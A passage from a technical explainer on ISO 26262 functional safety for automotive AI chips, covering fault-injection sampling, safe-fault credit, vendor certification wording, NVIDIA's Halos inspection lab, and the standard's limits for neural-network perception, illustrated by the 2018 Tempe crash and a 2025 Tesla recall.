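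*Leveraging Statistical Random Fault (SRF) Sampling for efficient Functional Safety* (Sharma, Bhattacharjee et al., 2024) applies this approach to a neural processing unit at Samsung. For one block, three samples of 4,800 faults each gave coverage of 74.6%, 73.5% and 74.8%. The sampling error is about one percentage point either way, so the three results are consistent. The team kept the lowest figure, then raised the coverage by adding test scenarios for signals the workload had not reached. Sampling cut the simulation time by more than 70%.

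This arithmetic is valid only if the sample represents the faults that will occur on the road. A plain random draw from the list gives every signal the same weight, although some circuits fail more often than others. The workload may also leave parts of the chip idle. Statistical margins don't cover differences between tools either. On AutoSoC, the two tools' results were 2.2 points apart with no sampling involved.

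Harmless faults raise the required number of injected faults further. *Whose Fault Is It*, a conference paper on fault analysis, recommends larger samples when the circuit masks more faults, so that enough of the injected faults cause failures. About 7% of transient faults led to a wrong result in the unprotected version of the satellite accelerator, so a vendor would have to inject about 4,300 faults to collect 299 harmful ones. Gate-level simulation is so slow that Tedeschi and colleagues had to use smaller network layers for fault injection than for their other tests.

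### May a vendor count masked faults as safe?

If more than nine in ten transient faults do no harm in an unprotected accelerator, a vendor has good reason to ask for credit for the harmless ones. Suppose that all 150 FIT in the compute array of the invented chip are transient faults and 93% of them are safe. Even without safety mechanisms, only 10.5 FIT would then count against the array, and the chip's SPFM would rise from 92.7% to 97.65%, enough for ASIL C.

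There are strong physical reasons to expect masking. *ENFOR-SA* describes how a corrupted number disappears when the array multiplies it by zero, so the step that turns negative values into zeros helps. In the array that paper studied, faults in the first columns did more damage because data passes from there to the later columns. An error that leaves the array may still vanish in the network's later layers.

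ISO 26262 allows this credit through its formula for the failure rate that a mechanism misses, which includes a factor for the share of safe faults. ISO also explains that a high SPFM can come from the design itself as well as from safety mechanisms. Tan, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) add in *SafeGen* that calling every fault dangerous once it reaches a module's output is too pessimistic. For example, a fault in an auxiliary counter can reach the output but barely affect the main control loop. They tested their grading method on a motor controller, so their results support the principle more than any particular figure for an AI accelerator.

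As with error correction, a vendor may not use masking to reduce the base failure rate. Rajaram reads ISO 26262 as ruling out any reduction by the architectural vulnerability factor, the probability that a bit flipped by radiation causes a visible error in the final output. This keeps engineers from counting the masking twice. If 1,000 FIT of transient faults are 93% safe, 70 FIT remain. An engineer who received 70 FIT as the base rate and applied the 93% again in the FMEDA would report 4.9 FIT.

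That settles where the masking goes in the calculation, but not how much of it a vendor can prove. The 50% default in the Texas Instruments tool is well short of 93%. The share is hard to prove because it depends on things the chip vendor doesn't control.

One of them is the network. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, fired short electromagnetic pulses at a commercial AI accelerator while it classified images. They tested three networks, with 256 pulses for each and 512 images per pulse. They used the same pulse, position and strength every time.

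| Network | Little or no change | Small loss of accuracy | Collapse until reload | Device stopped responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |

With ResNet-18, 57% of pulses had little or no effect, compared with 25% with VGG-11. These aren't natural error rates, because the pulses were aimed at a spot already found to be sensitive, and a pulse disturbs far more of the chip than one particle does. The accelerator is also a USB stick, not an automotive part. But every network ran on the same chip, so a masking figure measured with one network can be badly wrong for another.

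The "collapse" column shows how a campaign can undercount harm. In those trials, accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the network, while the device kept returning answers as normal. Collapse also occurred when the pulse came before the first image, with the network loaded and the chip idle. A simulation that stops after one image would record a single wrong answer and miss the thousands that follow.

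The amount of masking also depends on the input. Fault injection with clear daytime images will show more masking than occurs on a dark road, where the network only just detects a pedestrian.

Then someone has to decide what counts as a harmful error. Kučerák and colleagues treated a trial as unchanged if accuracy moved by no more than one percentage point, or about five images in 512. That threshold is sensible for sorting laboratory results, but five wrong frames might be too many for a braking function. Checking only the final label has the opposite weakness to checking every bit, because it can miss harmful errors. The network may still report "pedestrian" after a fault has moved the pedestrian's detected position half a metre towards the kerb.

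Software updates make the evidence out of date even if the vendor got all of this right. Carmakers now send them to cars over the air, and *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve et al., 2026) lists revalidation and new evidence among the burdens of every update. A retrained network has different weights and zeros, so its fault masking has to be measured again. If the chip was developed out of context, the vendor doesn't know even the first network it will run.

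It is safer for a vendor to claim as safe only the faults that cannot cause an error in any network, such as a flip in a register that the next operation always overwrites. Whether other faults are safe depends on the customer's network, so claims about them belong in the safety manual as assumptions of use, with the carmaker repeating the measurement after each update. Better sampling can reduce the number of fault injections this requires. *TreeFI* (2026) describes a method that chooses faults according to the values in the network, and it needed about 45 times fewer injections on average than ordinary random sampling for the same 1% margin. On ResNet8, which is small enough to test every fault, the method's error stayed within that margin. However, it injects faults into the network's intermediate values, so testing faults in the accelerator's control logic still requires a simulation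 of the hardware.

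## What have AI chip vendors had certified, and by whom?

Vendors of AI chips usually hire an outside company to review their safety evidence, including the FMEDA and the fault-injection results behind it. Chips that run driving software typically achieve ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL B or C for random hardware faults. Vendors often shorten this to "ASIL D" in announcements, where "certified" can refer to a company's procedures, a finished chip or an operating system.

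### Who issues certificates, and what they read

ISO writes the standard but doesn't certify anyone against it. Commercial testing companies do, including TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland in Germany, SGS in Switzerland, and exida. The vendor chooses and pays the company.

ISO 26262 doesn't require a vendor to use an outside assessor. At ASIL D it requires an assessment by someone independent of the department that developed the product, but that person may work for the same company. Vendors pay for an outside certificate largely because it helps them sell. The chip maker Artery Technology (2026), for example, calls its new certificate a gateway to the high-end automotive supply chain.

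Accreditation bodies in turn audit the testing companies' competence and impartiality, against ISO/IEC 17065 for firms that certify products and ISO/IEC 17020 for firms that inspect them. Each accreditation has a scope, a list of the standards and methods it covers. A well-known firm's accreditation may not cover ISO 26262, so customers need to check the scope.

Assessors mainly read the vendor's documents. For Xavier, NVIDIA's SoC for automated driving, TÜV SÜD first assessed the development process, then the chip's architecture and finally the finished product. According to Hicok's *NVIDIA Xavier Achieves Industry First with Expert Safety Assessment*, the audit covered 1,400 work products, which are the documents and results that ISO 26262 requires from each stage of development. Xavier has nine billion transistors and thousands of safety mechanisms. Assessors could not recalculate the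 coverage of every mechanism, so they mostly judge whether the vendor's methods are sound and its documents consistent.

NVIDIA announced an earlier step separately, in *Making the Grade*. A vendor can therefore make several safety announcements about one chip before anyone has assessed the finished product.

### What the main claims cover

| Product | Systematic faults | Random faults | Assessor | What the assessor looked at | Date |
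|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Xavier chip | D | C | TÜV SÜD | Process, architecture, finished chip | 2020 |
| NVIDIA Orin chip | D | B | TÜV SÜD | Concept and finished chip, as an SEooC | 2023 |
| NVIDIA Orin board | D, not split by fault type | | TÜV SÜD | Concept only | 2023 |
| NVIDIA Thor chip | Process up to D | B | TÜV Rheinland | Inspection report, contents not public | 2026 |
| NVIDIA DriveOS 5.2 | B | Not applicable | TÜV SÜD | Operating system | After 2020 |
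| NVIDIA DriveOS 6.0 | D | Not applicable | TÜV SÜD | Operating system | 2025 |
| Hailo-8 chip | B, not split by fault type | | Unnamed outside body | Concept only | By January 2022 |
| Artery | D | None | SGS | Development process, no chip | February 2026 |

The two operating systems have no random-fault rating because software doesn't wear out. Burke reports in *Safe Travels* that TÜV SÜD found DriveOS 5.2 suitable for safety-related applications up to ASIL B.

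NVIDIA's April 2023 post *Driving Toward a Safer Future* gives the ratings for Orin. Orin performs up to 254 trillion operations per second, against Xavier's 30 trillion, but its random-fault rating is one level lower. ASIL B allows about three times as large a share of the chip's failure rate to go unprotected as ASIL C does. NVIDIA gives no reason for the change. Orin has far more arithmetic circuits to protect, so NVIDIA may have decided that the higher rating was no longer worthwhile. Thor, which is faster still, has the same ASIL B rating. Texas Instruments made a similar choice for the main domain of its TDA4VM.

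The Orin board is rated ASIL D, although its chip is rated ASIL B for random faults. Both ratings can be correct if other parts of the board check the chip's results. But TÜV SÜD had assessed the board only as a concept, so the rating means the design should reach ASIL D, without evidence that the built board does.

None of these announcements includes an SPFM or a rate of missed faults in FIT. A customer has to get those from the FMEDA.

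### How to read the wording

A process certificate confirms that a company's procedures are good enough to develop products at a given safety level. Artery headlined its press release "ISO 26262 Automotive Functional Safety ASIL D Certification", but according to the text, SGS certified Artery's process for managing functional safety. The text doesn't mention any particular chip, and Artery may have used the process for all, some or none of its chips. The certificate also doesn't cover random faults.

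A concept assessment covers the safety requirements and the planned architecture. The assessor can find a missing safety mechanism but can't confirm that the planned ones work, because the design isn't finished.

An outside certification organisation reviewed the safety concept of the Hailo-8 accelerator at the end of the architecture phase and found no gaps, according to *Functional Safety Solutions* (fschirrmeister, 2022), a post on the blog of Cadence, which helped design the chip's safety features. The team ran fault injection only after this review, and corrected the defects it found. The post calls the finished chip "compliant" with ASIL B but mentions no outside assessment of it.

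Hailo and Cadence invented a memory protection scheme for the chip's neural-network core that takes up much less area than parity or error-correcting codes. Because the scheme is new, the evidence for it has to come from tests on the actual design, and the concept review took place too early to include them.

The post's title gives the rating as "ASIL-B (D)", the notation for one half of a split ASIL D requirement. The post also mentions AEC-Q100, an industry qualification for chips that have passed stress tests such as heat and temperature cycling. AEC-Q100 covers reliability and does not raise the ASIL.

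A product assessment is the strongest of these, because the assessor looks at the finished design and the evidence from testing it. The result applies only to the named product and version. In January 2025, NVIDIA told investors that DriveOS 6.0 conformed to ASIL D "pending certification release". In NVIDIA's announcement that month, the chief executive of TÜV SÜD Rail said final certification activities were still pending. By May, a product brief from NVIDIA (2025) listed the software as certified. Thor runs the next version, DriveOS 7, which needs its own evidence.

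The same brief describes NVIDIA's chip as "safety assessed" and its operating system as "safety certified". The wording is careful because an assessment can end in a report without a certificate. In a robotics forum post, *DRIVE Orin achieves safety certification for ISO26262*, the same Orin assessments had already been called "safety certifications". But the post also includes the qualification that the ratings apply to Orin "as an SEooC", which is missing from NVIDIA's safety report.

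Other common terms commit the vendor to less:

| Wording | What it usually means | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "Compliant", "conforms", "meets" | Somebody, possibly the vendor itself, judges that the product satisfies the standard | Who judged it, and for which kind of fault? |
| "Targeting", "developed for" | The vendor designed the product with that level in mind | Has anyone assessed the result? |
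| "Ready", "capable", "certifiable" | A customer could get a system containing the product certified | What must the customer add? |
| "Supports ASIL D use cases" | The product can be part of an ASIL D system | Which other parts carry the rest of the requirement? |
| "Pre-certified" | One component already has a certificate | Which component, and which version? |

### What NVIDIA claims for Thor

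NVIDIA has used most of these terms for Thor, Orin's successor. In a 2025 post about a developer kit, NVIDIA wrote that Thor "has been developed for" ASIL D and that DriveOS 7 was "targeting" it. The post's comparison of Thor and Orin has a single safety entry, "Supports up to ISO 26262 ASIL-D use cases". The entry seems to cover both chips. If it does, it is compatible with an ASIL B rating for random faults, which is Orin's rating. *Take It for a Spin*, another NVIDIA post about the same kit, says that Thor "meets" the requirements of ISO 26262, without giving a level in that sentence.

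The most precise statement is in a brief on IGX Thor, the version of the platform for robots and industrial machines. NVIDIA rates the chip's development process as compliant up to ASIL D, and the chip itself as meeting the requirements for "random hardware integrity of ASIL B". Under IEC 61508, it rates the chip's safety island at SIL 3 and the rest of the chip at SIL 2. The February and June 2026 editions of the brief contain the same ratings.

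The brief also lists an "Inspection report by TUV Rheinland" among the documents for customers, but doesn't give the stage of development or the standard that the inspection covered. As of November 2026, NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the web page for its automotive safety products, cites "TÜV SÜD–certified development processes" but no product certificate for Thor. NVIDIA may hold one that it doesn't advertise, so a carmaker should ask for it and for a report on the automotive version of the platform.

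The public evidence therefore suggests that Thor is an ASIL B chip for random faults, developed under an ASIL D process with some outside inspection. "Developed for ASIL D" is consistent with that, but a reader could easily take it to mean more. An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's developer blog in March 2026 is less accurate, giving Thor's targets as "ASIL D/SC3 and ASIL/SIL 2" and omitting the B from "ASIL B".

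QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics* describes the company's safety operating system "along with NVIDIA IGX Thor" as pre-certified up to ASIL D. An operating system can meet ASIL D on a chip that meets only ASIL B for random faults, but the combination is not an ASIL D computer.

Hyperion, NVIDIA's platform for robotaxis, has two Thor chips, and NVIDIA states on its product page that the redundant computers, sensors and safety mechanisms "meet all ISO 26262 ASIL-D requirements". The page doesn't name an assessor. The claim is plausible in principle, but it depends on how the developer divides the work between the chips. If one chip drives and the other takes over only if the first stops working, nothing catches a result that is wrong but looks normal. If both calculate the same result, comparing them can reveal a mismatch but not which chip is wrong, as in a lockstep pair. A robotaxi therefore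 also needs a further check to decide which result to trust, or a simpler way to stop safely.

NVIDIA's June 2026 description of Halos Core, the successor to DriveOS, is equally hard to check. NVIDIA calls Halos Core "certified to automotive safety standards" and compliant with ASIL D, but again doesn't name the assessor or the certified version. Elsewhere, NVIDIA cites more than 30 certificates and assessment reports for its vehicle safety work and credits TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland with confirming compliance. A list giving the product, version and date for each certificate or report would be more useful than the total.

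### What the rating leaves to the customer

Assumptions of use are in the safety manual, which vendors of complex chips often don't publish. NVIDIA offers IGX customers a safety manual and an FMEDA, and it releases its application note on safety-related use only under a non-disclosure agreement. Its public documents still include several conditions of use.

The first concerns a part that one version of IGX Thor lacks. IGX Thor needs a second processor to monitor the chip and react to faults. NVIDIA describes it as "an independent microcontroller located on the carrier board", the circuit board that the computer module plugs into. NVIDIA sells the T5000 version as a bare module for customers who design their own boards, and it has only the safety island inside the chip. These customers have to choose the microcontroller, connect it and decide how the machine should respond to each error. NVIDIA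 supplies example firmware, but the customer has to show that the finished arrangement reacts in time. TÜV SÜD included the same duty in its conditions for the TDA4VM certificate.

In NVIDIA's car computers, a separate microcontroller acts as a monitor and also starts the built-in self-test, so a customer who left it out would lose both functions. On Thor, the self-test is meant to find latent faults, so a system that never runs it can't claim the latent fault metric that the FMEDA calculates.

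Safety features also depend on software settings. DriveOS Linux, NVIDIA's reference software for Thor, comes in three profiles. The table comparing them lists safety extensions as "Not included" in the development profile. The production profile turns them on by default and switches off debugging, logging and remote access. An engineer who tests a braking function in the development profile has tested it without the features that report hardware faults, and has to repeat the relevant tests in the production profile.

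NVIDIA also excludes some of its own software from safety use. As of June 2026, its robotics middleware, the layer between the operating system and the application, was available "but not yet for safety applications". A robot maker that uses it for a safety function has to justify that use without NVIDIA's support.

Customers can easily miss such conditions. In the forum thread *Safety conformant guidlines*, the owner of an IGX Orin, an earlier industrial computer, describes the device as "supposed to be safety conformant" and asks whether running the ordinary Ubuntu environment is enough. On IGX Thor it would not be, because the safety island, the microcontroller and the chip's error reporting would do little for the customer without the special software package through which applications use them.

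### NVIDIA's inspection lab

In January 2025, NVIDIA opened a lab, now called the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, that inspects how other companies build NVIDIA products into their own. The first participants were the car-parts supplier Continental and Sony's image-sensor business. By June 2026 the lab had 43 members, of which 16 worked on vehicles, 23 on robots and 4 on both.

The US-based ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited the lab under ISO/IEC 17020. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) classes the lab as a "Type C (second party)" inspection body. ISO/IEC 17020 reserves Type A for independent third parties, while a Type C body may belong to a company that designs, supplies or uses the kind of item it inspects. Such a body must have safeguards that separate its inspectors from the rest of the business, and nobody may inspect an item they helped design or supply.

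The scope attached to the certificate lists eleven kinds of inspection, all done by "review of documentation". In nine, the inspectors check whether a product meets NVIDIA's own requirements, which NVIDIA bases on public standards. For automotive hardware, these requirements come from the safety manual for NVIDIA's chips and a list of duties for system integrators, based on ISO 26262. For SOTIF, they come from NVIDIA's technical safety requirements for carmakers and suppliers. The other two use outside documents directly. One covers AI in safety functions, mainly under ISO/PAS 8800, and the other covers UN vehicle regulations.

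Checking partners against NVIDIA's manuals makes sense, because the chip's rating depends on its assumptions of use and NVIDIA knows those best. If a supplier builds a computer around Orin and leaves out a required voltage monitor, the lab's inspectors are well placed to notice. They are much less likely to find an error in the manual, because they treat it as the standard for their checks. They also wouldn't discover a monitor that appears in the documents but doesn't work. NVIDIA said at the launch that it expected to add testing, but the scope as updated in June 2025 still lists only document review.

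An inspection starts with a meeting at which the customer receives the checklists. A series of audits follows, each ending with a list of open points, and the lab then issues a report. A product that passes can be called "Halos Certified", which, according to NVIDIA's programme page, means that NVIDIA's experts have inspected its documentation. Membership of the lab means less than certification. The robot maker Agility, for example, was joining while it was still building NVIDIA's products into its system for detecting people.

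NVIDIA argues that the lab finds integration problems before they cause late delays, and that carmakers can reuse its reports as evidence when they seek certification or approval for the whole vehicle. When it announced the extension of Halos to robots, NVIDIA (2026) described the lab as preparing partners for certification by TÜV Rheinland, UL Solutions, TÜV SÜD, exida, SGS and CertX. It doesn't present the lab as a replacement for the usual assessors.

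ANAB (2026), the accreditor, quotes its executive director, Doug Leonard, as saying that AI safety evaluation carries weight only if the evaluators can demonstrate competence and impartiality, and that accreditation provides this demonstration. The argument has some merit, because many suppliers check their customers' designs informally and no outsider audits how they do it. NVIDIA has accepted such an audit, and its customers can read the lab's scope of accreditation.

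But ANAB promises "independent assurance" in its headline for the same announcement. Riccardo Mariani, NVIDIA's head of industry safety and the contact person on the accreditation certificate, also spoke of "rigorous, independent evaluation" of partners' technology in a statement by ANAB (2025) on the lab's wider scope. ANAB is independent of NVIDIA when it audits the lab, but the lab's inspection of a partner's product is not independent, since NVIDIA employs the inspectors, writes most of the requirements and benefits when the partner's product sells.

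Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, sees a commercial strategy in this. The evidence held by a partner with a Halos certificate is written around NVIDIA's manuals, and much of it would lose its value if the partner switched to another vendor's chip. This gives NVIDIA a reason to make passing the inspections attractive, though it doesn't make them less careful. A carmaker can use a component's Halos certificate as evidence that the supplier has read and followed NVIDIA's manual. The carmaker still needs its own tests of the component and an assessor with no stake in the platform. It should also check the date, because the lab's current accreditation expires on 2 January 2027.

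## Why can ISO 26262 not settle whether a trained network perceives correctly?

A carmaker can buy a certified chip, follow every condition in its safety manual and still build a car that fails to detect a pedestrian. Suppose the network gives each object in the camera image a score between 0 and 1 and reports a pedestrian when the score exceeds 0.5. On a dark road, it gives a woman in a black coat 0.41, and the car doesn't brake. The chip did not malfunction. Its memory held the right numbers, the checksums matched, and a second run on different circuits would produce 0.41 again.

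Suppose the network would have scored her at 0.81, but a particle flipped a bit and turned the score into 0.41. She is in the same danger, but the cause is a random hardware fault. The vendor's FMEDA includes the failure rate for such faults, and the chip's safety mechanisms should catch them. The wrong score from the fault-free chip has no row in the FMEDA and no effect on the SPFM or the PMHF.

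### Malfunction and nominal performance

The scope of ISO 26262's software part limits the standard to hazards "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems, and deliberately excludes their "nominal performance", meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken (ISO, 2018). The first edition's hardware part applies this exclusion even to systems that have their own performance standards, such as brakes and adaptive cruise control (ISO, 2011). The semiconductor part repeats it, so an assessor who rates an accelerator has no reason to ask what the network running on it can recognise.

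This division works well for older systems. Engineers can measure the stopping distance of working brakes on a test track, and ISO 26262 covers the ways they could fail. The division is harder to apply to a perception network because the errors it makes without any fault can be as dangerous as those caused by faults.

A missed pedestrian could be called a malfunction, because the carmaker intended the car to detect pedestrians. ISO's vocabulary gives this reading some support, since it counts unintended behaviour, judged against the design intent, as malfunctioning. Every copy of the car would miss the same pedestrian in the same light, so on this reading the miss is a systematic fault in the software. Part 6 of the standard, which covers software, would then have to prevent or find it.

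Both readings therefore lead to the same conclusion, provided that Part 6 can't do that job for a trained network. ISO wrote Part 6 for software that people program. It assumes that engineers can write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and measure how thoroughly their tests exercise that code.

### Why nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) checks whether each requirement in Part 6 of the 2011 edition still works when software learns from examples. The 2018 edition, which ISO confirmed in November 2024, keeps the same sequence of requirements, design, implementation and testing. A third edition should adapt Part 6 to machine learning, according to UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024).

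A complete specification allows exactly one output for every permitted input. "Switch on the brake lights when the driver presses the pedal" is close to complete. Salay and Czarnecki try describing a pedestrian as having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, in a standing posture. Almost anything that fits this description is a pedestrian, but it leaves out someone in a wheelchair, someone who has lost an arm, and someone whose head is hidden behind a sign. They also try a condition that every pedestrian meets, being less than eight feet (2.4 metres) tall, but this rules out lamp posts while letting in dogs, bins and parked cars.

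Adding more conditions doesn't solve the problem, because software also has to recognise a "leg" or "torso" in a grid of pixels, and these are no easier to define than "pedestrian".

Developers train a network on labelled images because they can't write a rule for what it should recognize. Salay and Czarnecki argue that these images can't replace a specification. A rule such as the one for brake lights covers every case, including untested ones, while a training set covers only the images in it. The set may contain few of the rare situations that matter most for safety, and the streets may change after developers collect it. Good results on the training images also prove little, because training adjusts the network until it gets those images right.

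Some requirements can still be stated exactly. For example, the correct label for a pedestrian doesn't change if the pedestrian moves to another part of the image or it starts to snow. Salay and Czarnecki call such rules partial specifications, and developers can test a network against them with altered copies of an image. These tests can show that a network is inconsistent, but a network that misses the woman in the black coat in every position, with and without snow, would pass.

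A carmaker can sometimes also avoid the hard requirement by choosing a stricter one that is easier to define. Salay and Czarnecki's example is to detect all obstacles within 10 metres, which engineers can program using radar, lidar (distance measurement by laser) and signal processing. That is enough for stopping in front of a pedestrian, but not for predicting what an obstacle will do next, since a pedestrian at the kerb may step out and a post won't. At motorway speeds, 10 metres is also far too short a distance to stop in.

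### Why traceability and test coverage break down

When engineers program a function, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the code. If the requirement is to ignore braking requests older than 100 milliseconds, one line compares the request's age with 100, and tests at 99 and 101 milliseconds check it. A trained network has no such line for "detect people in wheelchairs". Its behaviour depends on millions of weights that are also used to detect everything else, and no single weight is right or wrong by itself.

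Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), an opinion piece by a functional safety architect, rightly says that there is "no source code to audit in the traditional sense". It is less convincing when it attributes the problem to ISO 26262's assumption that software is deterministic, giving the same output for the same input. A network with fixed weights is normally deterministic too, and this one would give the woman 0.41 every time. The problem is that no written rule makes 0.41 wrong.

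Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of Part 6 remains usable for a trained network. They gave each verification or testing method one point where ISO recommends it and two where ISO highly recommends it, then calculated the share of points that remained usable under two conditions, averaged over the four ASILs.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
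| No specification, but people can understand the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people can't understand the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian-detection network usually has both problems, so at most the lower share in each column remains usable, which is about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods. The two researchers used their judgement to decide which methods were usable, and the exact percentages matter less than the size of the loss.

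Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. It fails in a different way, because a network reaches high coverage too easily. Part 6 lists three versions. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage checks that they take both sides of every decision. The strictest, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Parasoft, which sells testing tools, describes 100% coverage as the norm for safety-critical software. The measure is useful in ordinary code, since a branch that no test has reached contains behaviour that nobody has seen.

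Inference code, which runs a network, has few branches. A typical routine multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the products and replaces negative totals with zero. One photograph produces thousands of totals, some negative and some positive, so it is probably enough to reach 100% statement and branch coverage of that routine. If all the weights were then replaced with random numbers, the coverage would still be 100%, but the network would no longer recognise objects.

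Salay and Czarnecki mention substitutes that researchers have proposed, such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the test images activate. It may show that the images are too alike, but a unit can be active while the network gives the wrong answer.

Part 6 also leaves little room for a known error. Salay and Czarnecki read it as treating every failed test as serious at every ASIL, since programmers can correct any error they know about. A network that gets 99% of 10,000 test images right has 100 known errors. Its developers can retrain it on those images, but that also changes the weights it uses for the other 9,900, so they have to test everything again and will probably find new errors.

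Some errors always remain in a trained network, as with random hardware faults, but they count as software errors under ISO 26262, which sets no target for how many software errors are acceptable.

### What certified inference code secures

A developer can reply that the network is only data. The inference code is ordinary software, so a team can develop it to ASIL D. Part 6 also has requirements for configurable software, whose behaviour depends on separately supplied data, and the weights file could count as such data.

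Engineers can write and test requirements against many dangerous errors that have nothing to do with how well the network learned. For example, the car might load last year's weights after an update, or the camera software might swap the red and blue channels. A result might arrive 300 milliseconds late, or a conversion from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers might cut off large values.

Salay and Czarnecki find that interface tests and tests of memory use and running time apply directly to networks. They rule out back-to-back tests, which compare a model with the code made from it, but these tests are useful for checking a network's conversion for use in the car. Developers can run the same images through the original network on the training computer and the converted one in the car, and investigate any difference.

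Checks on the weight file, together with the chip's rating, give good evidence that the car runs the network its developers trained, unaltered and on time, but they don't show that the network perceives correctly. Engineers can compare most configuration data with something outside the file. For example, if a file gives the tyre radius as 0.33 metres, they can measure a tyre. They have no such measurement to show whether a weight should be 0.137 or 0.142.

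NVIDIA's ASIL D rating for its operating system has the same limit. It is evidence that the system will run a perception program reliably, whether or not the program perceives correctly.

### One miss in 10,000 frames

Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in only one frame out of 10,000. At 30 frames a second it processes 108,000 frames an hour, so it misses about 11 times an hour. The ASIL D target for random hardware faults is below 10 FIT, or one failure in 100 million hours, which is about a billion times lower.

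That comparison helps correct the idea that an ASIL D chip makes an ASIL D perception system. But it is a badly misleading measure of danger, because a missed frame does not necessarily violate a safety goal.

Cars don't usually act on single frames, because tracking software links detections over time and can carry an object forward for a few frames after the network loses it. At 50 km/h the car moves 46 centimetres between frames, so a gap of one frame hardly matters. Suppose the tracker can bridge three missing frames but not four. If misses were independent, the chance of four in a row would be 1 in 10¹⁶, and this would happen about 10⁻¹¹ times an hour. That is 0.01 FIT, a thousandth of the ASIL D limit, whereas counting every missed frame as a failure put the same network a billion times over the limit.

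The second figure is even less believable than the first, because misses aren't independent. The woman in the black coat looks much the same in the next frame, and whatever hid her from the network is still there. The average miss rate doesn't reveal whether errors cluster like this:

| How the 10.8 misses an hour occur | Effect |
|---|---|
| One frame at a time | A gap of a thirtieth of a second about every six minutes |
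| In runs of 30 frames | No detection for a full second about every three hours |

The car covers 14 metres during that second, and the tracker can't bridge the gap. Most such runs do no harm, because the pedestrian is on the pavement, or far away, or the radar detects her too. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 involves somebody in the car's path, and that the radar also fails in 1 in 100 of those cases. Dangerous misses would then occur at a rate of 0.36 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 per hour, which is 360 FIT. If the radar fails in 1 in 10 cases, the rate is 3,600 FIT.

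Those factors are invented, and each can change the answer tenfold or more. The per-frame miss rate includes none of them. A carmaker has to measure them on the road, separately for darkness, rain and other difficult conditions, because the camera and the radar may both perform badly in the same place. Even a network that achieved 10 FIT would not meet an ISO 26262 target, because the PMHF counts only random hardware faults.

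### Tempe, 2018

The best public record of clustered errors is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, recorded no sensor or system failure on the trip. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, and its lidar kept detecting her until impact.

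| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
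| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it never identified that the pedestrian was crossing the road. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but by design it delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and left the emergency to the human operator. The operator had been looking down, where her phone was. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

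On the road, these misclassifications were one failure that lasted more than four seconds, although a per-frame count would treat them as separate errors. Tracking should have compensated for the errors, but it made them worse.

The Tempe crash also shows how hard it is to decide which outputs matter for safety. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that if only an object's position is safety-critical, its label does not need the same rigour. In Uber's software, the label determined which movements the system considered and whether it kept the object's history, so a wrong label was enough to keep the system from recognising the danger.

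No ASIL on the computer would have changed the outcome, because the computer worked. The software requirements of ISO 26262 would not have helped much either. Uber's engineers could have tested in the ordinary way whether the tracker kept an object's history when its label changed, but they had designed it to discard that history. They had also made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so tests against the design would have passed.

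ISO 26262 covers cars in series production, so strictly it didn't apply to this prototype. SOTIF, which does address this kind of limitation, was still in development when Salay and Czarnecki wrote a few months later. Uber then changed the tracker to keep its history and added jaywalking to the predictions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

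### Tesla's car computers, 2025

The fault behind Tesla's January 2025 recall is much closer to what ISO 26262 is for. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025) describes a reverse current that could short-circuit the board of the car's computer when the car powered up, leaving the rear-view camera image blank. The recall covered 239,382 cars, and Tesla estimated that 2% had the defect. It knew of 887 warranty claims and no crashes.

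The hardware failure was not random. Tesla traced it to particular software releases combined with particular hardware versions and cold weather. Its remedy was a software update that changed the power-up sequence, plus new computers for cars that had already had the short circuit. Transport Canada (2025) called the same defect a "software problem".

An FMEDA would not have predicted these failures, because it covers only random faults. If each car had run for 500 hours, 887 failures would correspond to about 7,400 failures per billion hours, over seven times the total base failure rate of the hypothetical accelerator chip. The relevant parts of ISO 26262 are those on systematic faults, particularly the requirements on how hardware and software work together. The case is not evidence about perception either, since even a perfect network would not have helped a driver looking at a blank screen.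 Most drivers could still reverse by using the mirrors and looking over their shoulder, so a hazard analysis would probably give the function a low rating.

### Waymo's recalls, 2026

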